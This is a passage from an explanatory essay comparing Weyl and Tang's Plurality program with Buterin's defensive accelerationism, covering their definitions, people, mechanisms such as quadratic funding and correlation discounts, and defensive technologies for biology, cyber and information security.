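# The plurality program and defensive accelerationism: where they agree and where they part

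## What the two programs are and how they are connected

Plurality and defensive accelerationism (d/acc) are two programs about which technologies people should build and who should hold power once those technologies exist. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, lead Plurality. They want digital tools that help groups with different values work together without becoming alike. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, set out d/acc in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wants faster progress in technologies that protect people, as long as the protection does not give more power to a central authority.

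Weyl and Buterin have worked together since 2018, and Buterin contributed to the book *Plurality*. He has also written most of the direct comparison between the two programs, so the judgment that they are compatible comes mainly from the inventor of defensive accelerationism.

### The two definitions

*Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022) describes pluralism as a social philosophy that "recognizes and fosters the flourishing of and cooperation between a diversity ..." Weyl uses "Plurality", with a capital P, for the direction he wants technology to take on that basis. The definition is unusual in its focus on groups. Weyl objects both to philosophies that see only isolated individuals and to those that count only a single body, such as a nation or humanity as a whole. For him, a church, a profession or a language community matters in its own right.

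Many people whose views Weyl rejects could accept the sentence on its own, including religious conservatives and fascist theorists of the corporate state, who also gave groups a large role. So he added three conditions: the set of groups must be able to change over time, groups must answer to their members, and they should seek rough consensus on common goals.

By the time the book appeared, the name covered more than a definition. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, his long review of it, found four things under the one label:

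- a diagnosis of world politics as stuck between conflict and centralization;
- a general outlook that distrusts any single model of society and takes relationships between people seriously;
- a body of mathematical work on rules for voting and funding;
- Tang's practical experience in the Taiwanese government.

He thinks a person can accept some of these without the others. Somebody might want voting rules that take account of social ties and still believe that great works need a single author.

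D/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) describes it as building technologies that shift the offense/defense balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. This balance is how easy a technology makes it to harm others compared with protecting oneself. "Differential" means that he wants some technologies to advance faster than others. His examples of defensive technologies include air filtering, open-source vaccines and better computer security.

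Buterin also explains the formula by removing one part at a time, and he rejects all three results. Without "defensive", it is close to a decentralized version of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favors faster technological progress across the board. Without "decentralized and democratic", it becomes safety through central control, which at the extreme means everyone wears a surveillance device. Without "acceleration", it becomes an attempt to slow technology or economic growth.

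### The people

Weyl became known for *Radical Markets*, a 2018 book with the legal scholar Eric Posner that proposed new kinds of property rights and voting. In 2022 he and Tang were both on the board of RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes such ideas. Buterin says Weyl later moved away from treating people as separate individuals and came to think that voting and funding rules should also take the connections between people into account. Buterin sees a parallel with his own time at Ethereum, where he began by hoping to find a provably optimal governance mechanism and about five years later had worked out arguments that none can exist.

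Tang's contribution is mostly practical. As digital minister, Tang applied many of these ideas in Taiwan before the book appeared. Buterin describes Tang's project as putting Plurality into practice, first in Taiwan and then elsewhere, and Weyl's as developing the theory.

Puja Ohlhaver wrote the 2022 paper on soulbound tokens with Weyl and Buterin. She was also responsible for the sections of *Plurality* on virtual reality and brain-to-brain communication, and for much of its work on correlation discounts, rules that give less weight to votes or donations from people who usually act alike. Zoë Hitzig invented quadratic funding with Buterin and Weyl. Hitzig, a poet who also researches the economics of technology, spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she resigned that February over the introduction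 of advertising. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center then announced that she would give a talk in April on AI and the concentration of power.

### Basic concepts

A *blockchain* is a record that many computers share and update by common rules, so that no single company or government can quietly change it. Bitcoin uses one to track who owns which coins. Ethereum, which Buterin devised in 2013, can also run programs, so Fortune (2026) describes its promise as a global computer available to anyone. People call these programs smart contracts because they can hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met.

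A *token* is an entry on a blockchain that assigns something to an account, such as a sum of money, a ticket or a vote. Owners can normally sell their tokens, but the holder of a soulbound token cannot transfer it.

A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, keeps its funds and voting rules in smart contracts, and its members decide together how to use the money, often with one vote per token. Buterin is not satisfied with existing DAOs, and ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* mentions his call for more advanced designs.

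In his review, Buterin gives a plausible reason why a cryptocurrency programmer would take up political theory. Earlier tools from the same subculture, such as encrypted messaging, helped people get around governance by outsiders. But blockchains last for years and keep changing, and their survival depends on mathematical research and free software that somebody has to pay for. Their users therefore need a way to govern themselves and fund what they share.

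Things of that kind are *public goods*. Buterin's working definition is a project that is valuable to very large groups of people but has no obvious business model. His usual example is a small piece of software, maintained by one unpaid person in Nebraska, that many other programs rely on. Because everyone can use it without paying, it gets too little funding.

Public goods are a special case of *externalities*, which are effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. A factory's smoke is a harmful externality, and a neighbor's vaccination is a helpful one. The textbook argument that markets are efficient assumes there are no externalities.

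It also assumes that people act independently. Many mechanisms do, and they can fail under *collusion*, which is coordination among participants whom a mechanism assumes to be acting independently. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If three people bid $100, $90 and $20, the winner pays $90. The first two can agree beforehand, without breaking any rule of the auction, that the second will stay away. The winner then pays $20, and the pair can share the $70 they saved. Quadratic funding is more fragile. Buterin concedes that in its original form even two colluding participants can extract an unlimited amount of money.

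In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many people by opening many accounts. A new blockchain account costs almost nothing and requires no identity papers, so any scheme that gives each account an equal vote or payment is vulnerable. For example, one person with 101 accounts can outvote 100 people with one account each.

The two problems overlap because accounts with a single owner coordinate perfectly, but the problems need different remedies. Proof that each account belongs to a distinct human would stop an opponent with 101 accounts, but not 101 people who have agreed to vote as a block.

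### Chronology

| Date | Event | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Radical Markets* | Weyl and Posner |
| 2018 | Paper on quadratic funding | Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl |
| February 2022 | *Why I Am a Pluralist* | Weyl |
| May 2022 | Paper on soulbound tokens | Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin |
| November 2023 | "My techno-optimism", the first statement of d/acc | Buterin |
| 2024 | *Plurality* | Weyl and Tang, with many contributors |
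| August 2024 | Review of *Plurality* | Buterin |
| January 2025 | *d/acc: one year later* | Buterin |
| February 2026 | *New York Times* essay on leaving OpenAI | Hitzig |

The joint papers predate the name d/acc. When Buterin published the 2023 essay, he and Weyl had already spent five years, on and off, working on how large groups can pay for shared things and recognize their members.

The essay found readers quickly, and Roberts (2023) was recommending it in *Fortune* by 1 December. In a 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, told Buterin that both people who wanted to speed up AI and people who feared it had praised the essay. The same year, Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for companies that build defensive technology. In November, Devcon (2024), the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day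 d/acc summit on subjects from crypto security to biological defense.

Buterin's 2025 essay went further into policy than his first, with proposals on legal liability for AI and emergency limits on computing power. His statements since then have mostly been about Ethereum. Fortune reported that on 1 January 2026 he called on the network to become a "central infrastructure piece of a more free and open internet". In February, according to a summary by Multizone, he returned to AI and compared the push toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) with the unchecked speed and scale that Ethereum was meant to challenge.

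### Common ground and four disputes

The clearest similarity between the programs is their dislike of relying on a small group to rescue everyone else. Neither depends on the people in power being good or staying good. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power over AI into one organization would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Weyl and Tang fear an arrangement they call Technocracy, in which AI and a small elite produce abundance and share it out while treating everyone else's political views as unimportant.

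This is harder to practice than to declare. Péter Szilágyi, a former developer of Ethereum's main software, has alleged that five to ten people around Buterin have "complete indirect control" over the network through funding and attention, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. This is one insider's accusation, but it concerns the community where both programs have tried out their ideas.

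Buterin and Weyl also disagree, though less openly, about the scope of Plurality. Buterin ends his review by calling it a complement to whatever framework a reader already has, and a source of ideas for improving many kinds of mechanism. In 2022, Weyl had hoped for an agenda "even more ambitious and transformational than AI or Web 3" (Web 3 is the family of internet services that run on blockchains). Buterin's more modest reading suits someone who already has his own program, and it makes the two programs look more compatible than Weyl's reading would.

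Four disputes follow from this, and they run through the rest of the comparison.

One difference concerns markets and crypto. Buterin is fond of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. He admits that they are not Pluralist in Weyl and Tang's sense, since $1 million from one bettor counts for as much as $1 million from a million unconnected people. But in a February 2026 post, reproduced by LunarCrush, he wrote that the part of a governance system that sets preferences should not be financialized, though other parts may be if they are accountable to it.

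The programs also differ in whether they begin from cooperation or from defense. Weyl and Tang start with groups that could gain by working together, while Buterin starts with somebody who may attack. Both programs include many of the same tools, so it is hard to tell how much the starting point matters in practice.

Buterin contrasts Tang's approach to the state with that of the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, whose "network state" is an online community that acquires land and seeks recognition as a country. Srinivasan wants to build new institutions outside the old ones, while Tang let volunteers build better versions of government websites, which ministries then adopted. Buterin sympathizes with both approaches.

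The last dispute is over advanced AI and how radical a future to plan for. Weyl and Tang's hopes include 10% more economic output and two more decades of life. Buterin calls these very good outcomes but wants far more. Yet he also worries that if growth becomes faster than exponential, whoever starts slightly ahead may end up far ahead of everyone else.

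## The case for plurality

Weyl and Tang begin by arguing that a conflict between technology and democracy has damaged both. *A Widening Gulf*, a chapter of Plurality, describes two opposite threats. The "anti-social" threat comes from social media, cryptography and some financial technology, which weaken social ties and move money faster than elected governments can supervise it. The "centralizing" threat comes from machine learning and mass data collection, which let governments and a few companies watch and steer everyone else. Weyl and Tang borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule, where countries can stay free. They think information technology is now narrowing that corridor from both sides.

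Advocates of plurality also blame democracies. Most rich democracies have let public research spending fall as a share of national income, and their voting rules have hardly changed in a century. In 2022 the United Arab Emirates ranked 13th in the United Nations index of digital government and Saudi Arabia ranked 31st, one place ahead of Canada.

Weyl and Tang want technologists and defenders of democracy to trust each other again, so they accept grievances from both camps, including some that they admit rest on imperfect evidence. Their account therefore describes people's resentments well but is less reliable on what technology has caused.

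### Three futures

If technology has no fixed path, societies can choose among several, much as they once chose among communism, fascism and democracy. Weyl and Tang describe three choices, with names taken from the computer game *Civilization VI*: Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. Digital Democracy is their own program, which they call Plurality.

In the technocratic future, AI makes goods so cheap that scarcity almost disappears. Most of the gains may go to the few people who control the AI, so supporters of this future usually add a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Many of them also fear that AI will escape human control, which gives them a reason to restrict who may use it. Weyl and Tang see this outlook in both OpenAI's founder Sam Altman and the Chinese government's national AI plan. Its danger is authoritarian centralization,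 because people who depend on payments from a central authority have little power over it.

The libertarian future replaces politics with markets. Cryptography puts money and contracts beyond the reach of governments, and people who dislike one community leave for another. Weyl and Tang list *The Sovereign Individual*, Srinivasan's *The Network State* and the writings of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger hostile to democracy, among its central texts. The danger is conflict, since nobody is left with the means to settle disputes or pay for what everyone shares. They illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, in which people retreat into a virtual world while mafias and cult leaders take over the real one.

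Weyl and Tang do not want to keep democracy in its present form either. Buterin reports that Weyl sees stagnation as democracy's danger, because it changes so slowly that it loses ground to both rivals. American productivity, however, grew about twice as fast in the middle of the twentieth century as before or after, and Weyl and Tang's book blames the slowdown mainly on Technocracy and Libertarianism together. They argue that Technocracy steered research toward replacing workers, while Libertarianism led governments to leave industry to the market. For the claim about Technocracy, they rely on Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new kinds of work once roughly made up for automation but later fell far behind it.

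This history is the weakest part of the case. Weyl and Tang themselves mention other explanations, such as weaker unions and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They also say that Technocracy dominated technology for fifty years, but that the period's best-known inventions (the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone) fit neither vision. This makes it hard to be sure how dominant Technocracy was.

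Plurality is supposed to avoid all three dangers by making democracy advance as quickly as technology does. In *What is ⿻?*, a chapter of the book *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang define plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The symbol in the title, two overlapping squares, is their shorthand for the idea.

### A person as an intersection of groups

Weyl and Tang think Technocracy and Libertarianism share a mistake, which they call *monist atomism*. It is the belief that society consists of individuals and one large whole, with nothing fundamental in between. Libertarians give authority to the individuals and technocrats give it to the whole.

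The "Connected Society" chapter of *Plurality* identifies the same assumption in three ordinary institutions. Private property usually has one owner. Official identity rests on a birth certificate, which ties a person directly to a state. Voting treats citizens as interchangeable, whatever groups they belong to.

Their alternative comes from Georg Simmel, a German philosopher and a founder of sociology, who argued that individuality grows out of belonging to many groups. In a small village, he observed, people live, work and worship with much the same relatives and neighbors, so one group largely defines them. In a city they work with one circle, worship with another and support a political cause with a third. As the circles multiply, fewer people share exactly the same combination. A nurse who speaks Welsh, sings in a Catholic choir and plays chess may be the only person with that combination,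 even if thousands share each trait.

A simple hierarchy cannot represent overlapping groups. About 6% of the world's Catholics live in the United States, and about 23% of Americans are Catholic, so neither group fits inside the other. A federal constitution, which places towns inside states and states inside a nation, covers only one kind of membership.

Weyl and Tang also draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that a decision should be made by the people whose lives it affects. Railways and radio had created new groups of affected people who did not match any existing jurisdiction, and Dewey thought a real democracy would keep forming new publics to govern such things.

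This is why they want institutions to consider relationships as well as individuals. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl supports this step with several formal models. One starts from the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter has an independent and equally good clue to the truth, a vote by all is more likely to be right than a vote by a few. But clues are rarely independent. Ten friends who read the same newspaper and report that a bank has failed supply roughly one piece of evidence, while three strangers with different sources supply three. Agreement among people from separate groups therefore deserves more weight than equal agreement within one group. Correlation discounts turn this reasoning into a voting or funding rule.

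Another model concerns the computers that check a blockchain's records. Engineers often measure safety by how many of these computers an attacker must capture. But viruses spread between connected computers, so an attacker can capture a large cluster at once. Weyl concludes that a system that requires agreement from distant clusters is harder to defeat than one that only counts computers.

He draws on seven such models and leaves their full analysis for later. They give good support for weighting agreement across groups, but less for his stronger claim that groups matter in themselves, because someone who cares only about individuals can accept all of the statistics.

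Weyl and Tang separate their program into a description of society, a value judgment and a plan for technology. They use Simmel for the description, but they credit the value judgment, that societies succeed when they turn their diversity to good use, to the philosopher Danielle Allen. Moebius (2021), in *Georg Simmel's political thought*, calls Simmel's own politics a "liberal-Nietzschean aristocratic individualism". So a person can accept Simmel's theory of identity without sharing Weyl and Tang's democratic politics.

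### Why no single model should govern

Weyl's pluralism also covers knowledge. He denies that any one form of reasoning, or any test of merit, can find the best way to order society. He points to how badly attempts at unity have gone. Economists begin with scarce private goods and rational individuals, while sociologists begin with shared goods and groups. Even within economics, specialists in taxation mostly ignore market power, and specialists in industry mostly ignore inequality. Scholars who bridge two fields usually create a new one, as when economics and psychology produced behavioral economics. Weyl, who used to speak Esperanto, also cites the limited success of that invented international language.

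Plurality's *Living in a ⿻ World* makes the same argument from natural science. Gödel's theorem ended the hope of a complete set of rules for mathematics. Buterin contributed the example of three bodies that attract one another, which can move so chaotically that no simple formula predicts their paths. Yet engineers predict the behavior of trillions of particles well enough with cruder ideas such as temperature, so different scales need different models.

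These analogies don't show how to run a parliament, and Weyl and Tang warn against taking them too literally. The research they cite on science itself is more relevant. In those studies, independent teams with varied methods and sources produced more reliable findings than closely linked teams that kept working together. A government that relied on one model would give up that check on its errors. An optimizer, whether a planning office or an AI, would also need an agreed goal, and pluralists doubt that a single goal can capture the values of different communities.

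The book includes a serious doubt about this project from one of its heroes, Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). Wiener hoped for a science that could improve society but did not believe it was possible, because he thought people are too much a part of their societies to study them with the precision of physics. This is a good argument against a single planner, but it also counts against anyone who designs voting rules from mathematical models of social ties.

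Weyl condenses the view into five principles, which he applies to institutions and to bodies of knowledge alike:

- Recognition: a group has a standing of its own, beyond the sum of its members.
- Subsidiarity: a group controls the matters that mainly concern it.
- Neutrality: the rules between groups do not favor any of them.
- Cooperation across diversity: support from many different groups counts for more than equally strong support from one.
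- Adaptation: the list of recognized groups changes as society does.

Weyl expects neutrality and adaptation to be the controversial requirements. Many older power-sharing systems fail on adaptation. Lebanon, for instance, reserves public offices for particular religious communities, whereas Weyl wants groups to be recognized without permanently fixing which ones count.

Buterin notices that neither the five principles nor the book includes any idea that some views are better than others. Weyl and Tang write a lot about combining perspectives and little about ranking them. The studies of science give them a partial answer, since a claim that survives checks by independent groups deserves more trust. But this gives no special help to a lone expert who is right when everyone else is wrong.

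### Weyl's move from *Radical Markets*

Weyl did not always think this way. In *Radical Markets*, he and Posner tried to repair markets and democracy with better incentives for individuals. One of their tools was the Harberger tax, under which an owner declares a price for a property, pays tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Owners have reason to declare an honest price because a high one raises their tax and a low one risks losing the property. Another tool was quadratic voting, which gives many small contributions more weight than a single large one of the same total. One token each from 1,000 people counts as much as a million tokens from one person.

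Quadratic voting assumes that people are self-interested and corrects for the fact that they contribute too little to things they share. But friends, relatives and members of a congregation already care about one another, so they may contribute without extra encouragement. Weyl came to see that the rule overcorrects for such close-knit groups and gives them too much influence. His remedy, which uses Buterin's work, reduces the correction when the contributors are close.

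This was partly a technical repair, but Weyl also changed his politics. He credits what he learned from other RadicalxChange board members, above all Allen, Tang and Christopher Kulendran Thomas. He wrote a series of essays with titles such as "Why I am not a Market Radical", "Why I am not a Capitalist" and "Why I am not a Technocrat". He largely kept his tools but gave up the assumption that the people using them are strangers to one another. Quadratic rules remain prominent in *Plurality*, and in 2022 Weyl was still using the Harberger tax as a model of good incentives.

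A rule that depends on relationships requires somebody to know what those relationships are. Weyl admits that this could require a single, complete record of everyone's social life, which would bring back the centralization he fears. He replies that computers can run many such calculations without gathering the data in one place, and he treats decentralization as a flexible limit on designs. Whether that works in practice is covered in the later discussion of digital identity.

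People might also hide their ties to avoid the discount. Weyl answers that membership brings status and support, which few people want to give up, though he grants that persecuted groups do hide. His answer is plausible for a church or a profession, but much less so for a few people who set up a scheme to collect matching money, because they gain by looking like strangers and lose nothing.

The objection Weyl finds most serious is that ordinary people may not accept rules they cannot understand. In *Plurality*, he and Tang concede that private property and one-person-one-vote spread partly because their simplicity helped people from very different backgrounds understand and deal with one another. Weyl proposes starting with small experiments in cities, companies, churches and online communities, and accepting simpler rules that work less well in theory.

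### Is the program too vague?

Buterin's first criticism is that the "Plurality vibe" combines claims that rest on separate grounds, so, as he remarks, a person can accept parts of Plurality without the rest. For example, it combines a belief about how to live, that healthy relationships are important, with a claim about design, that voting rules should measure social ties. He softens the criticism by comparing Plurality to nineteenth-century liberalism, which combined democracy with markets, though many people have since wanted only one of them.

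The comparison is fair to Weyl and Tang, since a political program does not have to be a proof. Still, they divide their own program into description, values and technology, which confirms that one part can be right when another is wrong. Evidence that correlated votes carry less information does not show that diversity drives progress, and a successful funding rule would not show that Simmel was right.

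The other, deeper criticism concerns plurality's preference for raising up whatever differs from the dominant forces in society. If nation-states dominate and all work by similar political logic, then billionaires, who can act on their own ideas, look like a welcome source of variety. If billionaire capitalism dominates and looks much the same everywhere, then more active nation-states do. Buterin thinks readers will choose between these views according to how they already feel about nation-states and billionaires.

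In 2022, two years before Buterin's review, Weyl addressed the charge of vagueness. He asked whether pluralists agree on enough to defend anything together, and whether loose principles let technical experts write rules that look neutral but serve the experts. He had often raised the second worry about other people's ideas. He cautiously hopes that a rule that works best under one model of society may work nearly as well under several others, or at least beat pure majority rule and pure markets. Pluralists could then agree on a small family of rules while disagreeing about which one to use, which would also leave experts less room to bend the details.

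If the hope proves right, it answers the question of whether pluralists stand for anything, but he has not shown that it is right. His reply depends on how well a mechanism designed for one setting performs in another, which he lists as an open research question near the end of the same essay.

A good result would not settle Buterin's case either. Anyone designing a rule that rewards independent support must first decide who is independent of whom. Grouping billionaires by their common interest in low taxes would reduce their influence, and grouping governments by their similar structure would reduce theirs. Weyl expects fairly broad agreement about who is connected to whom, even among people who disagree about whose judgment is best, but in Buterin's case people disagree about the connections themselves.

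Weyl also requires groups to answer to their members. An elected government answers, however badly, to millions of people, while a private fortune is controlled by one. Dewey's test would add that people affected by a billionaire's project should have a say in it. Together these principles favor democratic states over billionaires in most disputes about public power, though they give no such advantage to a dictatorship. The argument therefore depends mainly on the value of democracy, and the love of diversity adds little to it.

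Buterin is right about the diversity principle by itself, but less right about Weyl and Tang's whole program. His advice to add Plurality to whatever framework a reader already has makes the problem worse, because a reader who borrows the mechanisms without the commitment to accountable groups has no basis for choosing between the billionaire and the state.

### After the book

Weyl has since applied the argument to social media and debated its opponents in public. Microsoft's undated *News & features* list includes a proposal for "prosocial" media by Weyl, a researcher at the company, and several coauthors. Posts would carry labels showing the social contexts in which people accept them, and users could move from a divisive post to opposing views. The proposal applies Simmel's idea directly, because readers would see which circles accept a statement as well as who wrote it.

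The same list includes a debate with Yarvin over whether a chief executive with a dictator's powers should rule the United States. His position is hard to place in the book's classification of possible futures. Weyl and Tang group him with the libertarians, whose typical danger is supposed to be conflict, yet a dictatorship is about as centralized as government can be. Private power can apparently lead to either end of their corridor, conflict or centralized control.

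A more practical difficulty with the media proposal is that somebody must decide which communities exist and which of them accept a post, and even members of the same community often disagree about that. A wrong label does less harm than a wrong vote count because readers can still see the post and judge for themselves, so social media may be one of the safer places to find out whether people can agree on the groups.

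## The case for defensive accelerationism

Buterin begins with the good that technology has done for nearly everyone, whereas Weyl and Tang begin with the harm that technology and democracy have done each other. Roberts describes Buterin's essay of about 10,000 words, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had recently published a manifesto in praise of technology. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he does not believe that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies.

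### Why delay is costly

Buterin's main evidence is life expectancy over the last century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all caused visible drops, but the long-term rise is far larger. He told 80,000 Hours that life in Germany was significantly better in 1955 than in 1930, despite everything that happened in between. If progress outweighs even catastrophes of that size, delaying it by ten years causes a great many deaths. He thinks the American drug regulator is far too slow to approve medicines, and he complains that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

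Buterin accepts that technology's good average record doesn't show whether the next invention will be good. He thinks one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only if people set out to fix it. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and it is recovering. Solar panels became cheap because worry about the climate drew engineers and public money to them for decades.

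Buterin explains his position with a popular internet drawing of a boy at a fork in the road, where one path leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. In his version, a bear is chasing the boy, so the boy can't stand still, but he still has to choose the right path. The choice over AI worries Buterin most, but he argues that d/acc would be a good idea even if most fears about AI turned out to be wrong.

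### Mountains and steppes

Buterin uses "attack" broadly to mean any action against other people's interests that they feel they must respond to. Where attacks are easy to resist, conflict kills fewer people and destroys less wealth. Buterin also makes the less familiar argument that free and democratic government survives more easily under these conditions.

Switzerland is his main example. Its provinces, the cantons, hold much of the power, voters settle major decisions by referendum, and many Swiss do not know who their president is. Mountains make this loosely governed country hard to invade, and they helped it stay independent during the Second World War, when Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it.

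Buterin makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described stateless peoples whom lowland rulers could not easily reach. He thinks people on the open Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered, and that harsh rulers did well there. He also borrows the historian Sarah Paine's idea that sea powers tend to value trade and openness more than land powers do.

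These cases make the claim plausible, but they are few, and Buterin gives skilled politics part of the credit for Switzerland. Britain, his example of a sea power, was hard to invade but still conquered a large part of the world. Castles are a bigger problem for his claim, because they are about as defensive as a technology can be, yet they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from rival lords. Buterin acknowledged this difficulty in 2025, when he wrote that he wants defense of the Swiss kind, not the feudal kind. Easy defense therefore helps freedom only when ordinary people can have it, so his argument needs a separate condition about who holds power.

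His other reason for preferring defense comes from Gitcoin Grants, which uses quadratic funding to support projects around Ethereum. In its fourth round, some of the highest-earning recipients were Twitter influencers, whom some people in the community valued and others thought harmful. Quadratic funding lets donors say that something is good but not that it is bad, so in the extreme it would fund both sides of a war. Buterin proposed letting people also pay to take money away from a project in the next round, and many people hated the idea.

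He concluded that groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones, and that when punishing, they easily turn into mobs. Defensive technology reduces the number of punishments people have to agree on. People with good tools for blocking strangers online have less reason to fight over censorship, and a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

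### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technologies by the kind of threat. In the physical world he separates large threats, such as armies, from microscopic ones, such as viruses. In the digital world he asks whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. If they would, as with a thief who breaks into a digital wallet, he calls the protection *cyber defense*. He calls protection against misinformation *info defense*, because reasonable people often disagree about what counts as misinformation.

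In the large physical domain he is more interested in infrastructure than in weapons. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast or initial radiation, so he wants people to be able to live without long supply chains. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, and he would like an equivalent for electricity, such as solar power for every village. He is wary of weapons because someone who builds them for Ukraine can't know which war they will be used in a year later. Starlink is an awkward model, though, because it makes people less dependent on local cables but more dependent on SpaceX, the one company that owns it.

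Biology is the domain he has worked out best, and clean indoor air is his clearest example. He told 80,000 Hours to imagine a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects, with each case infecting 18 others. If buildings filtered their air or treated it with ultraviolet light, a virus particle might stay in a room for about a minute instead of an hour. He guesses that this could cut the number of people each case infects from 18 to 9 or less before anyone changed their behavior. Next would be nasal vaccines, which people could give themselves and small local facilities could make. He said many useful measures of this kind need no compulsion and would cost the government at most $5 billion.

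Weak cyber defense can concentrate power. Spam has made it hard to run a private email server, so a few big providers now dominate email. Many websites keep out abusers by refusing anonymous visitors. Buterin's alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A visitor could prove that she holds a valid passport from some country without revealing which citizen she is. The website could then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting anyone's name.

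For info defense, Buterin points to Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that adds user-written corrections to misleading posts. Its bridging algorithm favors notes endorsed by people who usually disagree, so a note that only one political side likes will not appear. This is very close to Weyl's idea that agreement across groups deserves extra weight. Buterin admits that "defense" is a stretch for tools that mainly help well-meaning people agree, and in 2025 he added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to make room for them.

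### A pandemic in 2042

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin combines the domains in a short story about a new virus in 2042. Prediction markets show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects it from a single breath. Open instructions for making a vaccine with the equipment of an ordinary modern medical facility should be available to anyone within weeks.

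In the story, most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. The main character has an immune condition and is more careful. An AI assistant that runs on the character's device recommends only the safest places to go, based on air readings that thousands of people share under strong privacy protection. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later without a lockdown, although the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

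The story is reasonable for a moderately contagious virus, but it leaves less room for failure than it appears to, and for the most contagious viruses nearly every part of the plan has to work. An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose the careful 60% follow the advice so perfectly that they neither catch nor spread the virus. Each case then infects 40% as many people as before, so filters and other passive measures must already have brought the number below 2.5 for the outbreak to shrink. In Buterin's worst-case plague, filters that cut new infections per case from 18 to 9 would leave 3.6, even with perfect behavior from the 60%. Better filters or fast vaccines would have to bring that below one.

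### Why all three conditions

Buterin has a separate reason for rejecting each version of d/acc that lacks one of its conditions.

A decentralized world without good defenses may not stay decentralized. Builders who spread technology widely without caring whether it favors defense may prevent the dictatorship they fear most. But where attack is easy, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and somebody can offer protection and then stay in charge permanently.

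To people who care about defense but not about spreading power, Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the center. He cites the Covid pandemic, which may have been started by the kind of risky virus research that several governments funded. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a backlash that he thinks could last for decades. The first example is weaker because nobody has settled where the virus came from, as Buterin acknowledges by writing "may." The mistake about airborne spread is a better example, because one wrong judgment at the top can mislead health officials in many countries at once. Buterin also objects to a milder form of central control, in which companies keep food or vaccine research away from public scrutiny.

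Buterin argues that if people try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He counts the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far, but says that such strategies cannot work forever. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who admires Buterin's essay, is more hopeful in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos, DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These examples are encouraging, but a country that secretly kept using them would gain no military advantage, and Buterin's argument about cheating is much stronger for technologies that bring military power.

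Buterin's idea of decentralization allows a role for government. He asks governments to pay for air filters, and he accepts some state intervention today to prevent a worse loss of freedom later.

### Other versions

People use similar names for quite different commitments. Some who call themselves d/acc keep decentralization and acceleration but drop defense, and openly say that their focus is offense. Buterin credits differential technology development as the root of his own view. This older idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and it calls for promoting protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones. It includes defense and some acceleration, but it does not require anyone to spread power.

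Entrepreneur First calls its startup program "def/acc". Its cofounder Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, describes defensive acceleration as building better defensive technology. Rob Wiblin explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that participants get living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for cofounders and ideas, and Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000 in the company. Participants then get another 12 weeks of help with raising money.

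Clifford's version keeps defense and acceleration but leaves out decentralization. A startup with investors to repay may do best by keeping its designs secret and selling them to a ministry. Balvi, a fund for work against airborne disease that grew out of a donation by Buterin, requires every project to be open source, so a company could easily fit Clifford's description and not qualify for Balvi's funding.

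But open source may not spread power as far as Buterin hopes. Nielsen says that anyone can in principle rewrite an open-source web browser, but only a tiny fraction of people are able to, and fewer have the time, so in practice he uses the browser he is given. Similarly, an open vaccine recipe helps a village only if someone there can make the vaccine. Outside experts can still check the recipe, though, and rival laboratories can make the vaccine, which may be enough for Buterin's purposes.

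### Can anyone tell attack from defense?

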